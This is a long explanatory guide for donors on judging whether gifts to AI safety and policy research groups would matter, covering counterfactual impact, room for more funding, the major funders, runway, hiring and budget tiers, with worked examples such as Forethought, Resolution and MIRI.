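# How a donor can judge whether money for AI safety or AI policy research would matter

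## The donor's question and where AI safety money comes from

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. AI policy research is about which laws, standards and institutions should govern those systems. AI companies and governments do some of this work. Nonprofits and university groups that depend on grants do much of the rest, and a donor can choose from hundreds of their projects.

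A donor choosing between research groups needs to know whether each would get the money anyway, as well as how good its work is. Suppose two equally good groups, Alder and Birch, each want $200,000 to study whether AI models can deceive the people who test them. A foundation has privately told Alder that it will pay if nobody else does. Every funder Birch knows has turned it down, and it will drop the study next month unless it finds the money. A gift to Birch would therefore make possible a study that otherwise wouldn't happen. Alder's study would happen either way, so a gift to Alder would leave the foundation with $200,000 for something else, which may be excellent or poor and which the donor did not choose.

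The *counterfactual* is what would have happened had the donor not given, and the effect of a gift is the difference between that and what does happen. Donors rarely know the counterfactual for certain, so they have to work with probabilities. If a study is worth V and the chance that someone else would fund it is p, the gift adds (1 − p) × V on average, plus whatever good the other funder does with the money it saves. For Birch, p is close to zero, so the gift buys nearly the whole study. If p were 0.8 for another group, the same gift would buy the equivalent of a fifth of a study on average.

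A *marginal donation* is the next sum given, judged by what it adds rather than by the group's average achievement. If a group spent $5 million and produced ten admired papers, its average cost was $500,000 per paper, but a donor can learn little from that average about what the next $100,000 would do. The group might hold the money in reserve for a year, or use it to keep the only engineer who can get a finished dataset released.

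American donors also need to know whether they are giving to a 501(c)(3) or a 501(c)(4). A 501(c)(3) is an ordinary charity, and most research groups are of this type. Donors can deduct their gifts to it, but the law limits its lobbying. A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely, but gifts to it are not deductible. For someone who claims deductions and pays 30% tax on the last dollar earned, giving $10,000 to a 501(c)(3) costs $7,000 after tax, while giving it to a 501(c)(4) costs the full amount. Companies make a similar distinction. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) classes the AI company Anthropic's 2026 gift of $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, as policy spending rather than charity.

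### The funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which says Coefficient is its main funder. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research rather than from applications.

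The other established funders are far smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and gave roughly $35 million in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million that year. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gives away a few million dollars a year in grants of about $5,000 to $200,000, mostly to individuals and new projects. Manifund, an online platform that publishes its grants, moved about $6 million in 2025, partly by giving individuals budgets to grant at their own discretion. LTFF and Manifund both take gifts from the public, so a small donor can use them instead of choosing projects alone. Manifund also maintains *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources, where a donor can look up who has already funded a group.

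The newer Lightcone Commons lets several funders share the cost of a project, with advice from the same evaluators. It comes from Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the discussion site LessWrong, and has decided its first round of grants.

AI companies also pay for some outside research. In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with philanthropic partners. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund's initial funding at over $10 million, about a hundredth of what Coefficient plans to spend in 2026 alone.

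The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could be far larger than all of these, though AI safety is only part of its work. It lists three initial programmes, including "AI resilience", which supports technical work on reducing AI's risks, and one for curing diseases.

Governments contribute mainly through AI safety institutes, public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute that test models and study their dangers. Private money has also helped these institutes indirectly. 80,000 Hours notes that many of their staff came from nonprofits and had learned the work on grant-funded fellowships.

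The last group of funders, Anthropic's founders and staff, has so far given little compared with what it has promised.

### From scarcity to the Anthropic listing

How often a donor finds a case like Birch depends on how scarce money is, which has changed several times. In the 2000s, few rich people took AI safety seriously. Small donors provided a substantial part of the budget of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 and which is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Other researchers worked at universities, as Nick Bostrom did at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A donor at that time could find several groups that plainly lacked money, and the main task was to compare them.

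As late as 2017, donors gave only around $9 million to the whole field, by 80,000 Hours' count. Open Philanthropy had taken up AI risk by then, and it went on to supply over half of the field's philanthropic money. This made the small donor's decision harder, because for nearly every group, a donor has to ask why Open Philanthropy has not funded it in full. It may have judged the work weak, it may never have looked at it, or it may be about to fund it.

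Funding was also erratic because it depended on a few people. Sam Bankman-Fried was a leading backer of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money does the most good and that has supplied much of the funding for AI safety. His support ended in 2022 when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed, and Good Ventures withdrew from some areas in 2024. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the head of an animal welfare charity says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

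Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and three large streams of giving depend on its stock. The sums below either come from Canelakes, who used the closing price of 23 November, or are simple conversions to that price.

| Channel | Worth at $87.64 a share | How firm it is | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|---|
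| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company wholly owns | about $74 billion | The company has already put in the shares | The company has announced no timetable |
| Employees' pledged shares, plus one to three shares from the company for each | about $70 billion | Employees have pledged under a formal company programme | After a lockup of up to 180 days |
| The seven co-founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | about $118 billion | Not legally binding | After a lockup of up to 365 days, with some shares eligible earlier |

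In its filing for the listing, Anthropic calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Their value also changes with the share price. In late October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the latest private share price. Less than a month later, the same 80% was worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83.

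None of the three channels is reserved for AI safety. Pollard found global health and animal welfare charities preparing for the same money, and reported that at least one founder will soon give to a savings programme for American children. Research groups also won't necessarily receive money as soon as a lockup ends, because many employees will probably give through donor-advised funds. These accounts let donors take the tax deduction immediately and choose recipients later, and the law sets no yearly minimum on payouts.

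Large funders are already changing what they do because they expect this money. On 30 November Coefficient and Good Ventures promised a further $3.5 billion to global health programmes that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends. Reid (2026) explains in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that they are spending faster now, and building up projects for later donors to support, partly because they expect far more funding for such programmes in the coming years. Although that decision concerns malaria and not AI, it shows that what would happen without a gift depends on when the gift is made. A group that cannot find $200,000 in December 2026 may have several offers by the following autumn, if it is still operating.

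### Money pledged, available and granted

Most confusion about how much money the field has comes from adding together pledges, available money and grants. A pledge is a stated intention to give. Money is available when a funder holds it, is free to spend it and is willing to spend it on this kind of work. A grant is money that has gone to a particular recipient, and money can pay salaries only once it reaches this stage.

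The OpenAI Foundation shows how much the amounts at each stage can differ. At the end of 2025 it held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, more than any other American charity, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Its grants that year came to about $41 million across all causes and more than 200 organisations, or 25 cents for every $1,000 of assets. The comparison is a little unfair, because the foundation began the year with some $14 million on hand and OpenAI completed the restructuring that created the stake only in October. Its giving has since picked up. In the eight months to early December 2026 it approved $1 billion of commitments but paid out only several hundred million dollars, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*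 (2026).

Money can also go unspent because funders lack good projects to fund. For a 2025 call for technical safety research, Coefficient Giving expected to spend about $40 million over five months and had funding for "substantially more" if the applications were good enough. By September 2026, its *Project Tailwind* was advertising for founders to start new safety organisations. A shortage of grantmakers also limits Coefficient Giving's spending. A donor therefore can't assume that every good project in a well-funded field has money, or that an unfunded project means the field is short of it.

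80,000 Hours' best guess is that philanthropists had given less than $5 billion in total to AI safety by mid-2026. This rough upper limit is the most useful figure for money already granted. It excludes government budgets and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, so it covers only the philanthropic funding that a donor would add to.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture and a critic of the field, traces much of the money behind groups worried about AI to a small circle of donors. She put that circle's spending at more than $1 billion, Fortune (2025) reported. That minimum, from late 2025, is consistent with the upper bound of $5 billion for mid-2026.

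A report from the Bull Moose Project, an American advocacy group, is harder to reconcile with that ceiling. It puts spending by a network of donors around Coefficient at $5.9 billion so far, with another $37.8 billion pledged. The commentary *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's account of these numbers deceptive, and the objection is fair. The $5.9 billion exceeds 80,000 Hours' estimate of all philanthropic spending on AI safety, so it probably includes gifts to other causes. By Pollard's count, Coefficient alone has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, but that sum covers global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety. The Bull Moose Project's own figure for gifts to candidates, advocacy groups and AI safety organisations is $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. The $37.8 billion matches the Anthropic founders' pledge at a valuation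 from early 2026. The founders have not yet paid that pledge and need not spend it on AI.

The largest numbers are forecasts for all of philanthropy. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told the news site Semafor on 3 September 2026 that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that this is a modelled projection and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, which Anthropic has since done. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe puts giving by Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation at $37 billion to $100 billion a year. With figures like these, according to 80,000 Hours, AI safety could receive as much every year as it has received in its whole history. That would require 5% to 14% of the new money. The share is plausible, given how many people at both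 companies worry about AI safety, but nobody has promised it.

All of this depends on the share prices of a few companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026), the founder of Manifund, describes asking colleagues in October how likely the leading AI companies were to lose some 80% of their value within two years. One of them passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% and thought the true figure was higher. These are guesses, but a fall of that size would cut the $144 billion in Anthropic's fund and employee programme to about $29 billion. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth in AI, in which case SFF and Coefficient would have less to give at the same time.

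## What it means for a research group to be short of money

Almost every research group would accept more money, so a donor learns little from a request for it. GiveWell has almost never come across a charity whose representatives said it had enough money. The value of the next gift depends on what it would buy and whether the donor could buy something better elsewhere.

A group is *funding-constrained* for a particular sum if two things are true: the sum would buy work at least as good as the donor's best alternative, and nothing else the work needs would run out before the money does. In symbols, let G(x) be the expected good from a group with a budget of x dollars. If the group already has B dollars, the donor is considering a gift of d dollars, and a dollar at the best alternative would do an amount of good a, the first condition is

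G(B + d) − G(B) ≥ a × d

The second condition covers staff, supervisors, computing power and access to AI models. A donor needs this condition because the first dollars of a large gift can be enough to satisfy the inequality even if the rest achieve little. Whether another funder would pay instead is a separate question.

Every term in the inequality can change. A group may be short of $100,000 but have no good use for $1 million. It may be short in March but have enough by June. Two donors assessing the same group in the same week can also rightly disagree if one knows of a better use for the money.

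*Room for more funding* is the amount a group could still spend before the next dollar does clearly less good than it would elsewhere. How large a drop counts as clear is partly a matter of definition, according to the encyclopedia entry *Room for more funding*. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017) separates three versions of the idea. On a strict reading, money beyond some point achieves nothing, which hardly anyone believes of a real charity. On a relative reading, a group has room until the donor's money would do more good elsewhere, so its room shrinks whenever the donor's next-best option improves. The third version applies in the few cases where the value of more money drops so sharply at one point that donors with quite different alternatives would all stop there.

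GiveWell uses the relative version. In 2020 it counted about $200 million of room for more funding. It left out GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people and could absorb enormous sums, because it had set its minimum standard above its estimate of what GiveDirectly achieves per dollar. So a group may be able to spend a great deal and still have no room for more funding from a particular donor.

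### Why the value of money falls in steps

If a group pays for its best projects first, each further dollar should do a little less good than the one before. For research, the Centre for Effective Altruism suggests a logarithmic curve, on which doubling a group's budget halves the value of the next dollar. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, guessed that ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much. The Centre also works out the curve this guess implies, on which total good grows with the budget raised to the power of 0.3, and the next dollar does about 30% as much good as the average dollar so far. Karnofsky's guess was an intuition about one range of giving, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

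Groups hire whole people, which smooth curves don't show. Cedar, an invented group, has four researchers and $400,000 of the $600,000 it needs for next year. Its director tells a donor that another $200,000 would keep Cedar open, a further $150,000 would hire an engineer who has already passed the interviews, and $450,000 beyond that would pay for three junior researchers. The director would have no time to supervise the juniors, so they would get much less done than they could elsewhere. In the table, one point is the good that $1,000 would do at the donor's best alternative.

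| Tier of Cedar's budget | Cost | Value in points | Points per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | $200,000 | 600 | 3.0 |
| One more hire | $150,000 | 210 | 1.4 |
| Expansion | $450,000 | 270 | 0.6 |

Plotted on a graph, the last column descends in steps, and the alternative is a horizontal line at 1.0. The steps drop below that line after $350,000, so Cedar's room for more funding is $350,000.

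Giving Cedar the full $800,000 would produce 1,080 points, compared with 800 at the alternative. The gift satisfies the inequality, but only because the survival tier is so valuable. It fails the second condition because Cedar would run out of supervision before it spent all the money. The donor would do better to give Cedar $350,000 and the alternative $450,000, which would produce 1,260 points in total.

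If another donor secures Cedar's survival in the spring, its room for more funding falls to $150,000. If the engineer then takes another job, Cedar has no room until it finds someone as good. If instead nothing changes at Cedar but the donor finds a project twice as good as the old alternative, the engineer is no longer worth funding, and only the first $200,000 still makes sense.

A donor with $20,000 can't fund any of these tiers alone. Whether the gift is useful depends on how much other people give, which the donor usually doesn't know. Suppose Cedar has secured its survival and other gifts will leave it short of the engineer's cost by anywhere from $0 to $150,000, with every amount equally likely. The $20,000 then has a 20 in 150 chance of covering the shortfall. Multiplying that chance by 210 points gives an expected 28 points, or 1.4 per $1,000, the same rate as for the whole tier.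 Uncertainty about the shortfall therefore makes the expected value of a gift rise steadily with its size, even though Cedar gains the 210 points only if it raises the full sum. A commenter made a similar argument about indivisible projects in the discussion under MaxDalton's *Returns Functions and Funding Gaps* (2017).

The calculation fails if the donor knows that Cedar will stay $100,000 short whatever happens, because the $20,000 will then go into reserves or pay for something less useful. Timing also matters. According to the same discussion, a group that receives small, unexpected sums will probably spend them on the least valuable items on its list, whereas a large sum promised in advance lets it plan for something more ambitious. Ten gifts of $15,000 spread over a year may never pay for the engineer, even though they add up to the right amount. Small donors can avoid this problem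 by agreeing to give together.

### A post at the Future of Humanity Institute

In 2011, Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford estimated that about $200,000 would pay for a postdoctoral researcher for two years, including travel, administration, conferences and a share of overheads. The online discussion *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* reports this figure, and one participant there explained that funding limited how many positions the institute had, so another $200,000 meant another researcher. A donor with less could save up or join with others to fund a post.

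The extra researcher would probably not be as productive as Bostrom. The same participant said that academics rarely want to switch to a new research agenda, and guessed that one in two or three hires turned out as useful as Anders Sandberg or Toby Ord, two of the institute's established researchers. At $200,000 a post, each such researcher would cost $400,000 to $600,000. This is one well-informed observer's rough guess, but a donor could use it to compare the post with other options, which they couldn't do from the institute's reputation alone.

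Another participant objected that few of the institute's staff seemed to work on AI. Someone at the institute answered that this was partly because it had too little unrestricted money, so it had to seek academic grants that required less relevant work. If so, a private gift could both add a researcher and free existing ones to work on the problems they considered most important. The objection still has some force, because a donor who cared only about AI could not be sure what a new postdoc would study. A gift reserved for a post on machine intelligence would have been easier to track.

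In 2015, 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* reported that the institute and a similar centre at Cambridge had raised large academic grants but might not find enough talented researchers to fill their posts. Elon Musk had also just given $10 million for AI safety research, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, the amount it thought would cover the remaining good proposals. A donor who relied on the 2011 discussion in 2015 might have paid for a post that the institute could not fill.

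### Other problems that look like a shortage of money

A research group is short of money when more money would let it do more useful work, whatever the size of its current budget. Two researchers who live on $150,000 a year and want to keep working as a pair may have no good use for another $150,000, while a group with $5 million may have just interviewed four excellent people and be able to pay only two of them.

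An excellent record isn't proof either, since the group may already have funded its best ideas. How much worse the next project will be depends partly on how well the group can rank its options. In a discussion under *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, someone defending a research training programme said that its scholars' contributions were repeatedly better or worse than the staff expected, even after the staff had reviewed their research plans. The defender added that an extra scholar often let the programme support a mentor it would otherwise have turned away. A sceptic asked why the programme didn't drop its worst scholars, and the defender conceded that, other things being equal, the last person admitted should be somewhat weaker. If selectors can't predict who will do well, the last scholar admitted will be only slightly worse than the average, and the value of extra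 money will fall slowly.

Sometimes a research group lacks people or permission rather than money. GiveWell concluded that the surgery charity Smile Train was short of skilled surgeons but had enough money for its main programme. An AI safety group can be in the same position if it can pay salaries but has nobody senior enough to direct the work. A group that wants to test an unreleased AI model needs the developer's agreement, which a donation can't supply. But a group can usually rent computing power, so one that lacks it often needs money.

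80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* points out that a group may be short of money, of people with a certain skill, of both or of neither. Several organisations in 80,000 Hours' 2018 survey said neither was their main problem. They might instead have lacked managers, coordination or a clear idea of what to do next.

A shortage of people is to some extent a shortage of money, because a group can offer higher salaries, but the cost of hiring this way rises quickly. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an organisation with ten equally paid employees that raises salaries by 10% to attract an eleventh. If it pays everyone at the new rate, it spends an extra 1.1 of the old salaries on the new employee and 1.0 on the existing ten, or 2.1 in total. The hire may still be worth it, but a donor comparing it with other uses of the money should count it at about twice the advertised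 salary. Higher pay also does little to attract people who care mainly about other things, and it can't shorten the years it takes to train a senior researcher.

### Forethought and Resolution

Forethought, a British nonprofit, studies how the world might manage the arrival of AI systems far more capable than people. In late 2025 its leader wrote in *Forethought has room for more funding* that it "might soon be funding constrained". This meant that Forethought might want to make more job offers than it could pay for, because it was hiring and the applicants were better than expected.

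Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) describes budget tiers much like Cedar's. The baseline for 2026 is $4.1 million, with about 13 full-time posts, and the expanded budget is $5.1 million, with about 16. Forethought already had enough for the baseline until mid-December 2026. It asked for $2.4 million to continue at that level until June 2027, or $3.9 million to also pay for the expansion over the whole period, which accounted for the additional $1.5 million.

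The expanded budget would add $1 million and about three posts in 2026, or roughly $325,000 per post. That slightly overstates the cost of each researcher, because some of the extra money was for fellowships and events. At that rate, a $100,000 gift would cover less than a third of one post for a year.

The expansion seemed likely to meet the second condition in the definition, because Forethought had a strong pool of applicants, expected to hire at least three researchers and said that it might hire more if it had the money. The $2.4 million was less urgent, because Forethought could already pay its existing staff for another year. But the two parts are somewhat connected, because a careful employer may not offer someone a permanent job without knowing that it can pay them the following year.

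It is harder to judge whether an extra Forethought researcher would be a better use of money than a donor's best alternative. Forethought's leader described the work as a "high variance bet" that doesn't lend itself to numerical estimates. Longview and Coefficient Giving had both evaluated Forethought and were recommending it to other donors, which is some evidence that the work is good. Good Ventures had decided that Forethought didn't fit its preferences, so the funding gap could remain even though Coefficient's staff liked the work. These facts date from late 2025, so a donor considering a gift in December 2026 would need to ask how many offers Forethought made, how many people accepted and whether a lack of money kept it from hiring anyone it wanted.

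By contrast, Resolution, formerly called Sequent, is well funded. It works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, and plans to use AI to speed up its research. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is a base amount and the other $52 million depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". Coefficient Giving is its only initial funder and confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation.

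So about a third of the money depends on whether Resolution can find the people and put the computing power to use. This suggests Coefficient thought that hiring or the use of computing power might limit the group before money did. Resolution also has a source of further funding if hiring goes well. At this stage, it is very unlikely to be so short of money that a gift of $100,000, about 0.06% of the grant, would make a difference.

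A much larger gift later could matter more. Resolution expects to need more people and computing power in time, and wants to raise bigger sums from several funders once it has shown that its approach works. To ease a shortage of people, it already pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, though it can't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. Part of the base grant will go to researchers outside Resolution, so even a group that has no use for a small donor's money may pass some of its own to groups that need it.

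### Does the field lack money or people?

People in AI safety have argued about this for over a decade. In 2015, 80,000 Hours claimed that most of the causes effective altruists supported, including AI safety, needed people more than money. It counted a cause as short of a type of worker if one more paid worker of that type would achieve much more than extra funding equal to their salary. It later decided that the term "talent gap" had misled readers, some of whom thought it meant that any talented person could easily find a job. It now prefers to name the specific skill missing.

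The balance between money and people has also shifted back and forth. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* describes a suspicion around 2019 that the number of people was catching up with the money. By 2021, rising asset prices and Bankman-Fried's FTX fortune seemed to have put money ahead again. A donor who still relied on that assessment after FTX collapsed would have misjudged many groups' need for money.

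The best recent evidence about shortages of people comes from MATS Research, which runs a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. In the last quarter of 2025 it held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leaders and funders. The main shortage they described was of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, so groups with money to spend still turn promising people away and look for recruits who need little guidance. AI tools may be making this worse. Interviewees said that senior engineers get much more out of them than juniors, who often accept badly designed code without noticing. A few large organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal limits on headcount prevented it.

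MATS presents these findings as impressions from interviews, not as the results of a numerical survey. It chose the organisations itself and spoke to fewer people in policy than in technical research, so the findings are weaker evidence about policy groups. MATS also has a stake in the findings, since it trains researchers and was raising money when it published them. But it mainly trains junior researchers, so it had little to gain from reporting that the worst shortage was of senior ones.

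A wider review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about researchers. It projects that research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, while many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Senior researchers, research managers and experienced heads of operations are much harder to find. The review also cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers. It draws on the MATS interviews, and much of its other evidence comes from MATS and Coefficient's grantmakers, so it does not independently confirm what the interviews found. Its author had been in the field for four months and found almost no public information on what policy organisations need.

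But the same review also contains evidence that promising projects still go without funding, partly because grantmakers don't have time to look at them and partly because Coefficient doesn't fund some categories of work. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) calls for donors who will back early projects quickly, before the expected wave of new money arrives, on the grounds that money can buy things in 2026 that it can't in 2028. Some of the urgency came from the US midterm elections, which are now over, but a new project still can't pay its first few months of salaries with money due in 2028.

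Both sides can be right because they are usually describing different groups. *We need more nuance regarding funding gaps* recommends asking about a particular cause, size of organisation and range of funders instead of a whole movement. For AI safety, the breakdown is roughly as follows.

| Kind of group | What probably runs out first | What another $100,000 would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| A well-funded technical group with few senior researchers | Supervision | Add to its reserves |
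| A group with more good applicants than it can pay | Money | Cover part of a researcher's post |
| A good new project that no grantmaker has had time to assess | Money | Let the founders begin |
| A large organisation with a fixed headcount | Permission to hire | Very little |

The shortages also affect one another. A few large grants to familiar groups take less of grantmakers' time than dozens of small ones, so when grantmakers are scarce, established groups can have more money than they can use while new ones have none. Money can sometimes relieve a shortage of people if it pays for the right post. The 2026 review suggests that a good head of operations might allow an organisation to take on several more researchers, and that a good research manager need not be an outstanding researcher. A group that says it can't supervise any more juniors may therefore be able to make good use of a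 manager's salary, though not another junior's, provided it has someone in mind for the job.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how many additional senior people money could attract. If Resolution's salaries bring in experienced researchers from outside AI safety, then part of the apparent shortage of people was a shortage of money to pay them. If Resolution mostly hires from smaller nonprofits, the field gains far fewer people than Resolution does, and those nonprofits may need more money to keep their remaining staff.

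## Signs that a group does or does not need more money

To judge whether a particular group is short of money, a donor has to look at its accounts, hiring and dealings with other funders. Generalisations about the field aren't enough. None of these signs is reliable alone, but they are unreliable in different ways, so a donor can check one against another.

### Runway

A group's *runway* is how long its reserves would last at its current rate of spending. A group with $600,000 in reserves that spends $50,000 a month has a runway of one year. If the runway is short, the group must soon raise money, cut back or close, and a gift could determine which. Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons and research programmes, once tried to raise $954,800 in 21 days, enough to operate for about 12 months with eight full-time staff. Apart warned that it might otherwise have to close or shrink drastically,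 according to *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*.

A short runway doesn't prove that a gift would make a difference. Many groups live on yearly grants that their funders usually renew, so they always seem to be a few months from closing. Apart was still operating in July 2026, when it was seeking $820,000. The appeal may have worked, another funder may have stepped in, or the danger may have been smaller than it seemed. To tell which, a donor would need to know how much the appeal raised and from whom.

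A long runway suggests that the next gift will go into reserves, but groups disagree about how long a runway is prudent. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to avoid very bad outcomes from advanced AI, aims for 12 months, according to its *Center on Long-Term Risk Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* (2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) aims for at least 24 months.

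From 2016 to 2021, a donor writing as "Larks" used runway in yearly reviews of AI safety charities. Larks read each group's research from the past year and compared it with the group's budget, which gave a sense of average cost-effectiveness. To judge how urgently the group needed money, Larks then used a simple ratio:

runway in years = (cash + grants) ÷ next year's budget

Larks was sceptical of groups that wanted much more than about 18 months of reserves. A group that has a year's reserves in December can add whatever it raises that month, which gives it a margin of safety until the following December. Larks also thought large reserves free a group from having to convince donors that its work is worthwhile.

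Larks called these ratios only suggestive, and AI Impacts, a small research group, illustrates why. It spent about $90,000 in 2018 and held just over $400,000, enough for more than four years at that rate. But it planned to spend about $360,000 in 2019, and at that rate the money would last only 13 months. An ambitious budget can therefore make a group look short of money before it has spent any of it, and if hiring goes slowly, the money will last longer than the budget implies.

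A donor also can't use the ratio if a group doesn't disclose its finances. In 2021 the Future of Humanity Institute couldn't share its finances because Oxford had temporarily barred it from fundraising. Larks concluded that year that many of the groups doing the best research either already had strong finances or disclosed too little about them. Larks gave to the Long-Term Future Fund instead, but had many conflicts of interest and asked readers not to treat the gift as a recommendation.

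American charities file a public yearly tax return, Form 990, and some also publish audited accounts. Both are old by the time they appear. MIRI promises in *Transparency and Financials* to publish its 2026 accounts in late 2027. A donor should ask for the current balance and the budget the group used to calculate its runway.

### Hiring and budgets

A group that has interviewed someone, wants to hire them and can't pay them is very probably short of money for that post. It has already found a suitable person, which is often harder than raising the salary. In late 2025 Forethought came close to this position, but it was still evaluating candidates and could only predict a shortage.

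Vacancies are weaker evidence because they show only that a group would like to hire someone. In its December 2025 appeal, MIRI (2025) described several jobs it wanted to fill, including one for someone to track AI news and coordinate responses. It said it didn't yet know whether it would hire one or two communications staff or many more, partly because of its budget. A donor can find vacancies on a group's careers page, but only the group can say how many people passed the interviews and how many it turned away for lack of money. These numbers go out of date within weeks because good candidates take other jobs.

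A tiered budget shows what each additional sum would buy. Balsa Research, a small group that campaigns against an American shipping law, doesn't work on AI, but its December 2026 letter is a good model. The letter appears in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post by Balsa's founder, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. With $250,000, Balsa could continue much as it is and hire a part-time editor. With $650,000, it could grow as fast as it thinks is realistic in a year. It prices a national security analyst and an economic analyst at about $150,000 each and a part-time legislative drafter at $80,000. Those three hires total about $380,000, nearly all of the $400,000 difference between the tiers.

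The funding tiers show a donor that a total of $400,000 would pay for one analyst. Tiers can still mislead, since a group can list plausible uses for almost any sum. Balsa raises about $100,000 in a typical year and raised $280,000 in 2025, so a donor should ask whether it could manage more than double what it raised in its best year.

Apart's appeal also broke its costs down into $691,200 for staff, $156,000 for programmes and $107,600 for overheads, but it had no funding tiers. Raising $500,000 would have kept Apart open for about six months, so a donor could work out how long a gift would last but not which work Apart would give up first. The Center on Long-Term Risk's request for $400,000 covers both expansion and keeping its reserves at 12 months. A donor would need to ask how much is for each, because the two are worth different amounts.

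### What happened after the last appeal

If a group raised less than it asked for last year, a donor can check how the shortfall affected its work. If it dropped a project or lost a job candidate, it needed the money. If it carried out the whole plan, it either asked for too much or found the money elsewhere. MIRI's 2016 fundraiser ended $160,000 short of its target, but donations in November and December made up the difference. A donor who saw only the October total would have overestimated how serious the gap was.

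A donor can also wrongly conclude that a group does not need more money, because outsiders rarely see what it gave up, such as the papers a researcher it couldn't hire would have written. A shortfall also takes up staff time. MIRI missed its fundraising target again in 2025 and expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, until two large gifts arrived. The best check is to compare last year's appeal with this year's staff list and accounts, and ask the group about any differences.

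### Dependence on one funder and refusals by others

An adviser in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2024 grant round estimated that groups eligible for money from Good Ventures often get about 80% of their funding from it. One decision could cut off most of such a group's income. But the group isn't necessarily short of money, as Resolution's $160 million from a single funder shows. Dependence matters most when the main grant is about to end or the funder's priorities are changing. Donors can find many large grants in Manifund's *Trace* and funders' own databases. MIRI also lists the donors who have given it at least $500,000, though three are anonymous and it doesn't say how much each gave.

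A foundation's refusal is evidence that a proposal is weak only if the foundation refused it because of its quality. Suppose that half of all proposals are good and that a foundation funds 80% of the good ones and 20% of the rest. Out of 100 proposals, it will refuse 10 good ones and 40 others, so a refused proposal has a one in five chance of being good. But if the foundation refused because it never funds that type of work, or because the law prevents it from doing so, the chance is still one in two.

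Mowshowitz (2025) similarly warns in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that the best opportunities that large funders can easily recognise have probably been funded already, so what remains is worse on average. A donor who knows that other funders haven't heard of a project has much less reason to worry. The SFF adviser also saw reason for optimism about some refusals, because Good Ventures had stopped funding several categories of work and, by the adviser's estimate, groups in those categories had to be 1.5 to 3 times as cost-effective as others to get money.

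A small grant from an expert funder may not mean that the funder thought the group was weak. Mowshowitz, who was also an SFF adviser, gave the Effective Institutions Project less than he would have liked in hindsight, because of a quirk in how matching funds worked. He also passed over training programmes because he expected other advisers to support them. Funders seldom publish their refusals, so a donor usually has to ask the group why it was refused and then, with its permission, check with the funder.

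### When a group says it has enough

A group that turns down money or cancels a fundraiser is more believable about its needs than one that asks for more, because it gives up possible donations. In December 2024, MIRI (2024) dropped plans for a fundraiser because it expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years. It told supporters it was not "in urgent need of more funds", but still invited donations to gauge how much support its new strategy would have.

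Such statements go out of date quickly. A year later MIRI was trying to raise $6 million. Mowshowitz's 2025 guide listed the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, as needing no money "right now", but by July 2026 the project was seeking $456,000. Having "enough" money normally means having enough for the plan at the time, and the plan may have grown since.

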